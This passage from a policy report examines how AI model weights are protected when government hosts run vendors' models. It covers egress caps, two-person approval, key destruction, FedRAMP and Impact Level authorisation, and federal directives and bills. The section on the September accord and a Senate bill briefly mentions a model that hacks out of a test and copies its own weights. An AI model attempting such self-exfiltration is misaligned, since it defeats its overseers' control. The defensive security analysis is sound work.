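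Attestation is also weaker evidence when the host has physical access to the hardware. A vendor checks a signature remotely and infers that a genuine protected area produced it. If someone has extracted the secret keys used to make those signatures, the vendor may be unable to tell a forged signature from a real one. A vendor that relies on attestation is therefore partly trusting the host not to tamper with the hardware.

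Despite these findings, the technology should still stop an intruder who breaks in over the network, or an administrator who has a password but can't get into the machine room. Both are probably more common than a technician with laboratory skills. The host can add locked cages, tamper-evident seals and a rule that nobody opens a server alone, and it could let the vendor's cleared staff inspect the seals. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest levels require a protected area with defences against physical attack, and judging by the 2025 evidence, Intel's and AMD's designs don't have enough of these defences.

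### Narrow interfaces and approvals

A narrow interface lets people use a model without being able to read its files. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected area can communicate only through one predefined channel, and the program inside uses the weights only to run the model. It does not need a general file-transfer tool, for example. A short list of functions is also easier for both parties to check.

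Ordinary users of GenAI.mil already have a narrow interface, but designing one for maintenance staff takes more work. Engineers can diagnose many faults from error messages, temperatures and response times, so the host can provide those by default and withhold full copies of the machine's memory, which might contain the weights.

Some jobs require access to the weights themselves. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company grants this access. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically, so someone who later steals the employee's account won't have access left over from a finished job.

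A government host could require one of the two approvers to be a vendor employee. The host then couldn't copy the weights through normal channels without the vendor knowing. This rule is much stronger if the approval releases part of the key than if it only changes a setting, because an administrator may be able to change the setting back.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. It works for weights because they are so much larger than the text a model produces. Suppose that a host caps all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold a model at 10 megabits per second, and that the model's file is 1 terabyte:

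1 terabyte = 8,000,000,000,000 bits

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 bits per second = 800,000 seconds

800,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 9.3 days

Over an uncapped connection at 10 gigabits per second, the same transfer would take about 13 minutes and could finish before anyone had read the first alert. Nine days include at least five working days in which staff can notice the traffic, ask who authorised it and cut the connection. A looser cap of 100 megabits per second helps much less, because the transfer would take only about 22 hours.

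The cap needn't interfere with normal use. An answer of 1,000 tokens is about 4 kilobytes of text, so 10 megabits per second allows roughly 300 answers every second, or 27 million a day. Images, long documents and software logs are larger, so the host would have to set the cap to suit its own traffic. It could also set an alarm at a lower level, so that staff investigate unusual traffic well before it reaches the cap.

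The delay is useful only if someone is monitoring transfers. Anthropic says its own limits help expose unusual transfers so that security systems can block them, and that introducing the limits forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems. A host that knows what normal traffic looks like can recognise an abnormal transfer much more easily.

Administrators will occasionally have good reason to exceed the cap, such as moving a model to a new data centre. Each exception should need the same approval as copying the weights and should end when the transfer does. On a shared platform, the host also has to set a separate cap for each vendor's machines, because a single cap on data leaving the building wouldn't slow a transfer from ChatGPT's machines to Grok's.

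An egress limit does not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. At an air-gapped site, the main concerns are drives, backup tapes and the controlled transfers that staff use to bring in updates. The host has to disable or lock unused ports, keep a record of every storage device, and search people and equipment leaving the site. Encryption also helps, because a stolen drive is far less useful if the key was never on it.

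### Erasing the weights

When a host retires a model, switching off the machines clears the weights from working memory but not from disks. Overwriting a solid-state drive is unreliable because the drive can keep old data in spare areas that ordinary software can't reach. Physically destroying drives is safer but works only for those the host knows about.

If every backup is encrypted with the same key, destroying that key makes them all unreadable at once, including any that have been forgotten. This fails if anyone has saved the key or made an unencrypted copy. The host should therefore avoid writing decrypted weights to disk and should destroy any drive that has held them.

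Each host should also have its own key, so that the vendor can end one agency's access without affecting the others. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies with one key, since anyone who obtained it could read them all. They also warn that a thief can keep an encrypted copy for years, hoping that the key leaks or the encryption becomes breakable. Destroying the key promptly keeps it from leaking later, but the thief may still be able to break the encryption eventually.

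A vendor that holds the only key can destroy it without entering the host's building. If the host holds the key, perhaps because the machine is air-gapped, the vendor needs a signed record from the people who destroyed it. Attestation can show which program a machine is running, but no hardware can prove that nobody has another copy.

### What Anthropic publishes about its own controls

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described more than 100 new security controls, including egress limits, two-person approval, a ban on unapproved software on employees' devices, and extra reviews for changes to sensitive code. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or related roles. The company called its egress limits "preliminary" and said that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped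 networks.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and cloud rules stop anyone from saving weights outside approved storage. The systems also reject sensitive commands from unapproved locations, even if the sender has a valid password. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August edition lists the same ten controls but blacks out caveats on six, without identifying which six. Anthropic has a good reason not to publicize its weak points, but outsiders can't tell how complete the controls are.

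Anthropic says its ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and basic insiders, but not against state programmes that specifically target the company. The standard also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Until 14 May 2025, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Administrators of a government host would normally fall under the current definition, so even a host that fully met ASL-3 might not protect the weights from them.

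The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In it, the company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models with more dangerous abilities, the company recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but it doesn't commit to doing so alone. The policy also suggests that, once models can automate AI research, developers bound by a credible common safety regime needn't treat one another as threats to their weights. If governments and companies ever set up such a regime, rival vendors on one platform might accept weaker barriers between their models.

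Anthropic has become less optimistic about isolated networks. In the May 2026 version of its safety roadmap, it doubted that they were feasible within one or two years, and it delayed some long-term security research to work on quicker improvements. This doubt presumably concerned its own research and commercial systems, which many people need to use. Some copies of Claude already run on isolated networks. According to Anthropic's February risk report, Claude Gov runs on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user has at least a Secret clearance.

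It is less clear whether Anthropic's promises cover those copies. The 2025 report requires "third-party partners" to have equivalent controls, including approval before access, audit logs, insider-threat protections and separation from other systems. AWS seems to qualify as a partner. The list doesn't mention egress limits, and Anthropic doesn't specify whether the requirement applies in classified regions or how it would check compliance. An agency that ran Claude on its own hardware would be both a customer and a host, and the report doesn't say whether that would make it a partner.

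A partner's systems can expose a vendor's models even when the vendor's own systems are secure. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including the restricted Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. rud.is reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and that nobody accessed any weights. If someone stole a copy of the weights from a government host, Anthropic could not cancel it as it could the key.

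## What FedRAMP and Defense Department authorisation cover

A vendor whose staff can't enter a government data centre may want to rely on the government's own approval of it. Nobody inspects a host against RAND's levels, but government approval requires an outside assessor to test the host's security and an official to decide whether it is good enough. The checks continue while the service runs. However, officials designed FedRAMP and the Defense Department's Impact Levels to protect the government's data, and a company's weights benefit mainly because they are on the same machines.

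### How a FedRAMP authorisation works

Before an agency uses a cloud service, one of its officials has to accept the risk in a decision called an authorisation to operate. FedRAMP reviews the service once and shares the evidence, so each agency can make its own decision without examining the service from scratch. According to FedRAMP (2026), the programme began calling its own approval a "certification" in May 2026, which makes it easier to distinguish from the agency's authorisation.

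The cloud service's provider, either a vendor such as OpenAI or a cloud company such as AWS, first sets a boundary by listing everything the assessment will cover. Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), the list must include anything likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This includes staff and procedures as well as machines. The provider must also explain how information flows through the service and document any outside companies' services that its own depends on. FedRAMP wants the boundary narrow enough that assessors don't spend time on parts that don't affect security.

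The provider then chooses a certification class, which determines the set of security measures it must satisfy, called its baseline. These measures correspond to controls in NIST SP 800-53, the federal catalogue that the draft SL5 standard also uses.

An independent assessor tests the provider's claims. The provider usually hires the assessor from firms that FedRAMP recognises, which creates the same conflict of interest as a company paying its own auditor. FedRAMP allows assessors to discuss evidence and testing methods with the provider but expects them to stay independent enough to challenge it. Assessors must also check every applicable rule, and the 2026 rules added hundreds.

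FedRAMP makes the final decision on certification, and FedRAMP (2026) describes two routes to it. On the older route, an agency sponsors the service and authorises it first. On the newer one, the provider applies to FedRAMP directly.

After that, an assessor normally returns every year, and between visits the provider scans for vulnerabilities and reports significant changes. FedRAMP's public marketplace shows when a certified service is "in remediation". Since 2 November it has also listed the outside services each product depends on, so a vendor's product page may show whose cloud the product runs on.

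### The 20x reform and AI services

FedRAMP is replacing its older process, Rev5, with one called 20x. Rev5 relies mainly on the provider's written descriptions of its security, while 20x relies mainly on measured results. For example, one indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the provider logs and monitors changes to its service. This indicator corresponds to nine entries in NIST's catalogue. The provider can't use text from a generative AI model where FedRAMP asks for a factual record of a system's state.

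The reform began with two pilots. FedRAMP initially approved 12 of 26 submissions at the Low level and 8 of 14 at Moderate, with more to follow. The full rules came out in June 2026, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set the opening dates for the first three classes.

| Class | Former name | State of 20x in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pilot | Open to applicants since 3 August |
| B | Low | Open since 31 August |
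| C | Moderate | Open since 31 August; FedRAMP announced the first full certification on 2 November |
| D | High | Not yet open; FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a pilot on 15 October |

FedRAMP's classes reflect how much assessment material a provider supplies, according to Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Compliance 2026*. A higher class therefore doesn't necessarily mean better security. FedRAMP chose letters to label the classes partly to avoid confusion with the Defense Department's numbered levels.

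Class D matters most here because IL5 and IL6 both build on FedRAMP High. FedScoop (2026) reported that the Class D pilot would start in the first or second quarter of fiscal 2027, so by the end of March 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, although existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. If the pilot runs late, a new service might briefly have no ordinary route to High. The Defense Department can sponsor its own assessment when it needs a particular service, so this gap would probably delay a new AI host without blocking it.

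Since August 2025, FedRAMP has given priority to conversational AI products that federal workers would use routinely (GSA, 2025). To qualify, a product needed demand within the government, a place on GSA's purchasing schedule, and the ability to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. FedRAMP added ChatGPT to the priority list that September. The priority helped agencies get AI products sooner, but FedRAMP's purpose was still to protect agency data.

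FedRAMP is also moving towards certifying services that the government runs itself. On 16 November 2026 it announced a pilot for these, called Class G. A portal such as USAi could be a candidate.

### What IL5 and IL6 add

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) approves cloud services for the whole Defense Department and publishes the department's rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). DISA first grants a provisional authorisation, which means that a service is secure enough to hold the department's data at a given level. The official responsible for a particular military system then decides whether to accept the risk of using the service for that system.

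The provisional authorisation covers one service, not the company's other products or its building. A product that runs on another company's cloud inherits that cloud's security, including any weaknesses, but still needs its own approval. If ChatGPT Mil runs on a cloud company's machines, DISA has to consider both the product and the cloud.

These are the main rules in the guide's January 2025 edition:

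| | IL5 | IL6 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sensitive unclassified data, including unclassified national security systems | Classified data up to Secret |
| Baseline | FedRAMP High plus controls for national security systems | The same, plus controls for classified information |
| Separation from non-federal customers | Physical | Physical, on infrastructure dedicated to the service |
| Separation between federal customers | Virtual separation is enough | Virtual separation is enough |
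| Location | Under US legal jurisdiction | Under US legal jurisdiction, in a facility approved for classified work |
| Connection | Through approved network boundaries | Through private connections to the Secret network or other approved circuits |
| Staff with access | US citizens, nationals or other "US persons", such as permanent residents | US citizens only |

IL6 is a bigger step up than the shared baseline suggests. The host must keep its computing, storage and management systems in a closed environment, and it needs a contract with a federal agency before it can get its building cleared. A company without cleared premises therefore can't build an IL6 cloud first and look for a government customer afterwards.

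DISA has since revised the guide. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's account of the June 2026 edition, reports that the most important changes concern staff. Everyone with access to a system at IL4, IL5 or IL6 now needs at least a Tier 3 background investigation, the kind used for a Secret clearance. In the 2025 edition, IL5 staff who couldn't reach customer data needed only Tier 2. The new edition also counts everyone with system access, including support engineers and contractors, as an administrator.

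As in the 2025 edition, escorts are for people without electronic access, such as cleaners and repairers. According to InfusionPoints, a technician who isn't eligible to use the system can't use it under escort either. That appears to rule out the arrangement Microsoft used with its engineers in China. InfusionPoints sells help with these rules, so it has an interest in making them look demanding. It also notes that providers can work through a documented plan if some staff don't yet qualify. Even so, the wider background checks should help vendors, because support staff who can't read an agency's documents may still be able to reach the weights.

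The separation rules may also have changed. In 2025 DISA was reviewing those for IL5 in coordination with the NSA and promised an update.

DISA's guide defines impact levels 2, 4, 5 and 6, but no IL7. Other Defense Department policies cover anything above Secret, and the intelligence agencies offer approved clouds at those levels. The Department of War used the term IL7 in its May 2026 announcement of the classified agreements, which gives it some official standing. But a vendor told its model will run "at IL7" can't look up the requirements in the guide, as it could for IL6, and would have to get them from the agency concerned. They may well be stricter than those for IL6.

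### Whose loss the levels measure

FedRAMP and Defense Department authorisation both grade protection by what the government could lose, which is the main difficulty for a vendor. DISA defines an Impact Level by the sensitivity of the information and the harm from losing its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The weights' value to their owner does not affect that grade, even if they are worth billions.

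The worst category on FedRAMP's scale for the effects of a security failure is "debilitating", which means that most users lose the service or someone compromises most of the federal customer data in it. Suppose a thief copied ChatGPT's weights, OpenAI's most valuable file, from a government cloud and touched nothing else. Users would notice no interruption, and the agency's documents would still be secret. Once investigators had established this, the theft would rank near the bottom of FedRAMP's scale.

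The grade also depends on what people use the model for. An agency that uses a model to draft press releases needs much less protection than a military headquarters that gives the same model secret plans, even though either copy would give a thief the same weights.

Providers must report an incident to FedRAMP and their agency customers if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that the earlier rules covered even a "potential" loss, so the new definition appears narrower.

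A break-in that reached a running model would probably put users' prompts at risk too, and the provider would then have to report it. But if an administrator copied the weights from a storage system that held no agency data, the provider could reasonably conclude that FedRAMP's rule didn't apply. The rule also wouldn't require the provider to tell the vendor. This doesn't matter when the vendor is also the provider, but a vendor whose model runs as part of a cloud company's service needs a contractual right to be notified.

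If a cloud company expects to change owners, DISA requires it to warn the Defense Department and the company's military customers six months ahead, so that they have time to move their data. A vendor would want the same warning, especially if the buyer were a competitor, but the required notice doesn't go to vendors.

DISA expects cloud services to let the Defense Department encrypt its stored data and keep exclusive control of the keys, partly to protect the data from the host's employees and partly so that the department can erase it without the host's help. An AI vendor would want the same control over its weights, but the requirement gives the keys to the government customer.

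Both programmes can reasonably leave the protection of vendors' weights out of their assessments, because taxpayers fund these checks to protect government information and a vendor can refuse to deliver its weights if the terms are inadequate. The risk is that a vendor or an official takes "authorised at IL6" to mean that DISA has assessed how well the weights are protected.

### Whether the weights fall inside the boundary

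FedRAMP's scope rules don't mention model weights, so whether an assessment covers them depends on how one applies the general test for scope. A commercial model's weights are not federal customer data, because FedRAMP uses that term for material that agencies and their users supply. The weights can still fall inside the assessment boundary if they affect that data.

Authorisation almost certainly covers the copy of the weights in use, because it runs on a machine that processes agency prompts, and anyone who altered the weights could change the model's answers or stop it from working. Assessors should therefore examine the security of that machine. However, they would be assessing the weights as a working part of the service, and the service can keep working normally after someone has copied them.

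Whether the boundary includes a spare copy of the weights in storage is less clear. Tampering with the copy could affect the service once the host loaded it, which is a good argument for including it. But FedRAMP lets parts of a service have different security categories depending on the information they handle, so a provider might argue that a storage system with weights and no agency data needs only a lower category. The provider draws and documents the boundary, so two hosts with the same certification could treat the spare copy differently.

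Adapted models are even harder to classify. If an agency supplies its own documents to adjust a model, the documents are federal customer data, but FedRAMP's definition doesn't settle whether the adjusted weights are too. A vendor might welcome the stronger protection for the weights but object to the implication that the government owns them.

Authorisation normally doesn't cover the vendor's research copy of the weights, if that copy is on machines with no connection to the government service, or a copy that an agency installs and runs on its own hardware. FedRAMP excludes software that a company delivers separately for installation on agency systems, unless the company shares responsibility for operating it. DISA's guide covers only services that one organisation offers to others, so it doesn't apply to an organisation that assembles dedicated hardware for its own use.

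OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos seems to be outside both programmes. The laboratory belongs to the Energy Department, and FedRAMP's legal definition of an agency leaves out government-owned laboratories that contractors operate for national defence. Other federal rules protect the laboratory's classified network. But these two cloud programmes are least likely to cover the arrangement that gives the government the most control over a vendor's weights.

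### Controls that protect the weights anyway

Many of the required measures protect all the files on a machine, whoever owns them. Faster software updates keep out intruders whether they want documents or weights. Hardware login tokens, which DISA requires for the host's administrators at IL5, make a stolen password much less useful. Background investigations may exclude some people who would steal either kind of file, although they don't deal with conflicts of interest between vendors.

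Physical security helps for the same reason, since it makes it harder to walk out with a drive, whatever is on it. DISA lets the department treat a private cloud in a commercial data centre as if it were on a military site only if the equipment has its own cage, room or locked cabinets. An automatic system must also record everyone who enters and leaves, and the building's owner must watch the area with cameras and alarms.

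Network rules only partly address a vendor's concerns. DISA checks whether a host's internet connection could become a back door into the department's network, so it is mainly concerned with attackers getting in. A vendor also worries about someone copying out its model weights, which are a very large file. IL6's closed environment should hinder both, but IL5 doesn't require an air gap.

DISA's rules on tenant separation apply to government customers and their missions, such as an Army system and a Navy one. If both use a service that offers ChatGPT and Grok, the host has to keep the Army's data apart from the Navy's, but the rules don't require it to keep OpenAI's weights apart from SpaceX's. Even if DISA counted each vendor's deployment as a separate government workload, virtual separation would satisfy the rules at both IL5 and IL6.

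DISA's rules on separation, encryption and staff don't limit how many people may copy a commercial model, require several people to approve each copy, or give the vendor a right to inspect. These measures matter mainly for model weights. A host can add any of them voluntarily, and a vendor can ask for them.

### NIST's overlays for AI systems

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the catalogue of controls, is writing overlays that will show how to apply the catalogue to AI. These might cover weights more explicitly. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project to follow the president's order that agencies call AI "Super Intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) lists model weights, training data and configuration settings as components the overlays will cover.

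The project has moved slowly since it began with a concept paper in August 2025. NIST hoped to issue the first public draft early in fiscal 2026, which started that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline and asked for comments on the outline's structure and first selection of controls (NIST, 2026). The project's page, last updated on 20 October 2026, still listed no full public draft.

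The outline is for predictive AI, such as a system that estimates which loans will default, and not the generative models on GenAI.mil. NIST plans four other overlays, for generative assistants, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the developers of AI systems.

The developers' overlay is the most relevant to weights. NIST plans to link its controls to an earlier guide that identifies which parts of a model are critical for security and explains how to protect them. A vendor could use the overlay to secure its own copies, and a government host could borrow much of it. But none of the five planned overlays is specifically for a host that holds several competitors' models, so the most important questions about sharing could remain unanswered even after NIST finishes.

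The overlays will also be optional, and NIST invites organisations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they need. FedRAMP or DISA could make the overlays a condition of approval, which should be fairly easy because both already use the same catalogue.

### Comparing the standards

The table below compares the threats each standard is meant to deal with. "Addressed" means that its rules target the threat, and "partly addressed" means that they cover only some cases or help as a side effect. The marks are judgements about the rules, not about how well a particular host follows them.

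| Threat | FedRAMP High | IL5 | IL6 | RAND SL3 | RAND SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside theft of agency data | Addressed | Addressed | Addressed | Partly addressed | Partly addressed |
| Outside theft of weights | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Addressed | Addressed |
| A rogue host administrator | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Addressed |
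| One vendor's deployment reaching another's | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Partly addressed | Partly addressed |
| Physical access | Addressed | Addressed | Addressed | Partly addressed | Addressed |
| Compromised hardware supply | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Partly addressed | Partly addressed |
| The vendor's copies elsewhere | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Addressed | Addressed |
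| Source for the column | FedRAMP and DISA | DISA | DISA | RAND | RAND; Thiergart and colleagues |

The difference in purpose is clearest in thefts by outsiders. Each standard covers the kind of theft it was written to prevent, and partly covers the other kind because an agency's prompts and a vendor's weights pass through the same machines.

The government standards only partly address the threat of a rogue administrator. They vet the host's staff and protect the agency's data with the agency's keys, but they don't give vendors a similar defence for their weights. SL3 is meant to stop insiders, though RAND had the vendor's own employees in mind. SL5 goes further, with a proposed sealed device that would keep the weights from a machine's administrators.

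The government standards would rate higher on sharing between two agencies than they do on sharing between vendors. RAND restricts the use of shared machines but doesn't make clear whether rival vendors on one host count as separate organisations.

None of the standards fully covers compromised hardware. FedRAMP's baselines include controls on supply-chain risk, and DISA's guide has a section on assessing it, but checking suppliers can't prove that every chip is sound. The SL5 standard covers the subject more fully but is still a draft.

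As the last row shows, a government authorisation covers one service, while RAND's levels cover every copy of the weights that a company has.

### Why no Impact Level converts into a RAND level

Impact Levels rise with the sensitivity of the government's data, while RAND's levels rise with the strength of the attacker they should stop. IL5 is therefore not a rough equivalent of SL3, or IL6 of SL4, although both scales run from weaker to stronger protection and share many measures.

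Two imaginary hosts show why a table converting between IL and SL levels would fail. The first runs ChatGPT and Grok on the same machines in a closed Secret cloud, with virtual barriers between the agencies that use them. It could meet every IL6 rule on separation but would fall below SL3 if each vendor counts as a separate organisation. The second is a vendor's own data centre in Norway, with excellent controls on copying and a small group of trusted administrators, most of them Norwegian. It could in principle reach SL3 but couldn't get even IL4, because of its location and staff.

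RAND's levels are also cumulative, so a host that lacks one SL3 measure is below SL3 however good the rest of its security is. An IL6 site may have cleared staff and a closed network, which go beyond much of what SL3 requires, and still not limit how many people can copy a model.

The two systems can still be combined, since SL4 includes the FedRAMP High controls and the full SL5 standard is due to build on IL6. A vendor can therefore treat an IL6 authorisation as good evidence that a host has vetted its staff, secured its building and closed its network. The vendor would still have to ask who can copy the weights, who holds the key to them, and whose models are on the same machines.

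## Federal directives and proposals for protecting weights

FedRAMP and the Impact Levels grade a host by the sensitivity of the government's data, so they protect a vendor's weights only as a side effect. Since late 2025, Congress and President Trump have directly addressed the theft of AI models. Most of the resulting measures are voluntary, bind only federal agencies, or are bills that may never pass. The main exception is a section of the defense law for 2026, which explicitly covers model weights and requires the Defense Department to put security rules into its contracts.

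### The defence authorisation act for 2026

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) each year to set policy for the Defense Department. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the defense secretary to write a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. The framework covers the systems' weights, source code, training data and development methods, and it must address risks including theft, tampering, insiders and compromised suppliers.

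Section 1513 requires the secretary to match the protection to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. This fills part of the gap left by the Impact Levels, under which two copies of the same model can get different grades. Both copies should now need strong protection if the model would be dangerous when stolen. For the most capable systems, the strictest rules must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for work such as intelligence and military command.

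*CMMC for AI?*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the framework doesn't bind companies until the secretary writes it into the department's procurement rules. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the standards will then apply to all relevant contracts. They would cover any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department, including OpenAI as a vendor and a cloud company that holds OpenAI's weights. They may also cover the copies in the vendor's own data centre, since those are part of the same system. But a vendor could argue that the department hasn't "acquired" a model if it only pays for access to a service.

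Copies on the department's own machines are less protected. The framework must cover risks from the department's workforce, but a contract clause can't bind a military unit that runs its own server, so the department has to control that unit through internal policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), also from the U.S. Congress, required such a policy for all of the department's AI by mid-June 2026 and a report on threats and security measures by 31 August. The policy must address unauthorised access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Neither section applies to the Energy Department, so they don't protect OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos.

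Congress set no date for finishing the Section 1513 framework and required only a status update within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The secretary has to weigh the benefits of each rule against how much it would slow AI development. This is sensible, but companies could use it to argue against many of RAND's SL4 measures, which RAND expected to reduce productivity. Section 1513 doesn't mention separating one vendor's weights from another's.

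A third provision, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025), requires the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. The NSA must identify which parts of the technology would most help those states. Weights are an obvious candidate, although the section doesn't name them. No company or agency has to follow the guidance. According to the summary site Congress.wiki (2025), a similar bill from June 2025 did name weights and would also have required the NSA to plan for a scenario in which the government built its own highly secure AI systems.

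### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that the memorandum directed these agencies "to guard frontier models and the data centers that power them". The instruction in the memorandum itself, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is weaker, giving agencies until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI.

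The help that agencies give companies under the memorandum may include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which teams attack AI systems to find weaknesses, and assistance with vetting staff. Agencies may also strengthen data centre security and support research that companies can't do alone. The memorandum binds agencies but not companies, and a vendor can't sue if an agency doesn't provide the help.

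Trump's memorandum defines AI security to include the confidentiality of AI systems, which stealing a model's weights would breach, but it never uses the word "weights". The only attack it names in its offer of help is malicious distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers without permission.

The most useful instruction for copies the government holds is to write baseline AI security practices for use across the national security agencies. Officials had to submit these practices by 3 October for White House review before publication. A classified annex, due a month earlier, may contain stricter rules, but a vendor without clearances couldn't read them.

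Other instructions in the memorandum are likely to create more copies of the weights. Agencies must speed up the adoption of advanced models from several vendors. They must also set up exchanges of data and models that staff can access from multiple enclaves (separately secured networks). The memorandum doesn't specify whether these exchanges will include closed models or only open and government-built ones. If they include closed models, each network may need its own copy of the weights.

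The memorandum also affects who can hold the encryption keys. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no commercial entity has the ability to disable an AI system their missions depend on. A vendor that held the only key to its weights would have that ability even if its contract forbade withholding the key, so joint custody of the key would fit the policy much better.

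Read literally, the policy also conflicts with commercial cloud hosting, because a cloud company is a commercial entity that can switch off its own machines. Only government-run machines would fully remove that ability, and an agency using them would need its own copy of the weights. Officials probably don't intend to abandon commercial clouds, since other parts of the memorandum rely heavily on industry. Still, the policy gives agencies a reason to ask vendors for their weights when they might otherwise have accepted a hosted service.

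### The Genesis Mission order

Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, makes the Energy Department responsible for the security of its planned science platform. The energy secretary must meet requirements for classification, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity, though the Institute for Law & AI points out that the order cites no particular regulations. The order doesn't mention weights, but it covers the whole platform, which would include any vendor's model that the department installs there.

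Under the order, the energy secretary must set strict cybersecurity standards for outside partners who use the platform's datasets, models and computers, and must vet those partners to "the highest standards". If both Google and OpenAI supply models, these rules should restrict what Google's engineers can do on computers that hold OpenAI's files. But the order requires partnerships to preserve the security of "Federal research assets", and a vendor's weights don't clearly fit that description.

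The secretary must also develop standard model-sharing agreements and policies on ownership and trade secrets. The policies cover intellectual property developed under the programme, so they would apply to a model that scientists had adapted with federal data. A vendor that trained its model beforehand would need the sharing agreement to protect the original weights. The vendor could ask for limits on copying, notice of any theft and deletion when the agreement ends, but the order requires none of these. The department must also report to the president on the platform each year, but the order doesn't require the report to cover security incidents.

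### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord describes four layers of oversight. A company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole arrangement. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

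The controls that Mascellino describes are for dangerous models, including ones that break into other systems, and don't cover protecting weights from thieves. The two subjects overlap a little, because a model that hacked its way out of a test could also copy weights, perhaps its own. But a company could follow all four layers and still fail to stop a dishonest administrator from stealing a drive that contains the weights.

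The accord also does little to protect copies of the weights on government machines. It contains the companies' promises about their own conduct but no government commitments about its data centres. Microsoft and Amazon, which host other companies' models for federal agencies, aren't among the signatories.

On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four goals of their accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls "nonbinding". The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and settle minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also set a January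 date for board reviews. The January standards give the companies an early chance to add protection of weights, which the auditors could then check, though probably only at the companies' own sites.

### Bills before Congress

The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a June 2026 bill introduced by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, addresses the theft of weights more directly than any of the president's directives. It would require companies that supply frontier models to the Defense Department to report a theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report unauthorised access, credible evidence of an attempt, and a model's attempt to copy weights by itself under the same deadline.

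The department would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees of Congress, and the same deadline would apply to incidents it discovered itself. The bill doesn't require the department to tell the vendor, so a company whose weights were stolen from a military server might find out after Congress does. The bill also doesn't set any minimum protection against theft.

The House version of the 2027 defence authorisation act would set up a broader programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The programme would help vendors if the department counted a copied set of weights as an incident and shared the report with them. A summary from the House Armed Services Committee also lists a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, which could put more copies into military systems.

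In July, a motion to open debate on the Senate's version got 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House had passed the act, but only a committee had approved it in the Senate. Another House proposal, an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would cover AI weaknesses including the unauthorised "extraction or copying of model weights".

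Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three better-known proposals to regulate frontier AI more generally: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with powers to evaluate models and block dangerous ones. These powers concern what a model can do, and it is unclear from the published summary whether any of the three would also set rules for guarding weights.

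The SAFE AI draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could test a model without making another copy of it.

### Testing before release

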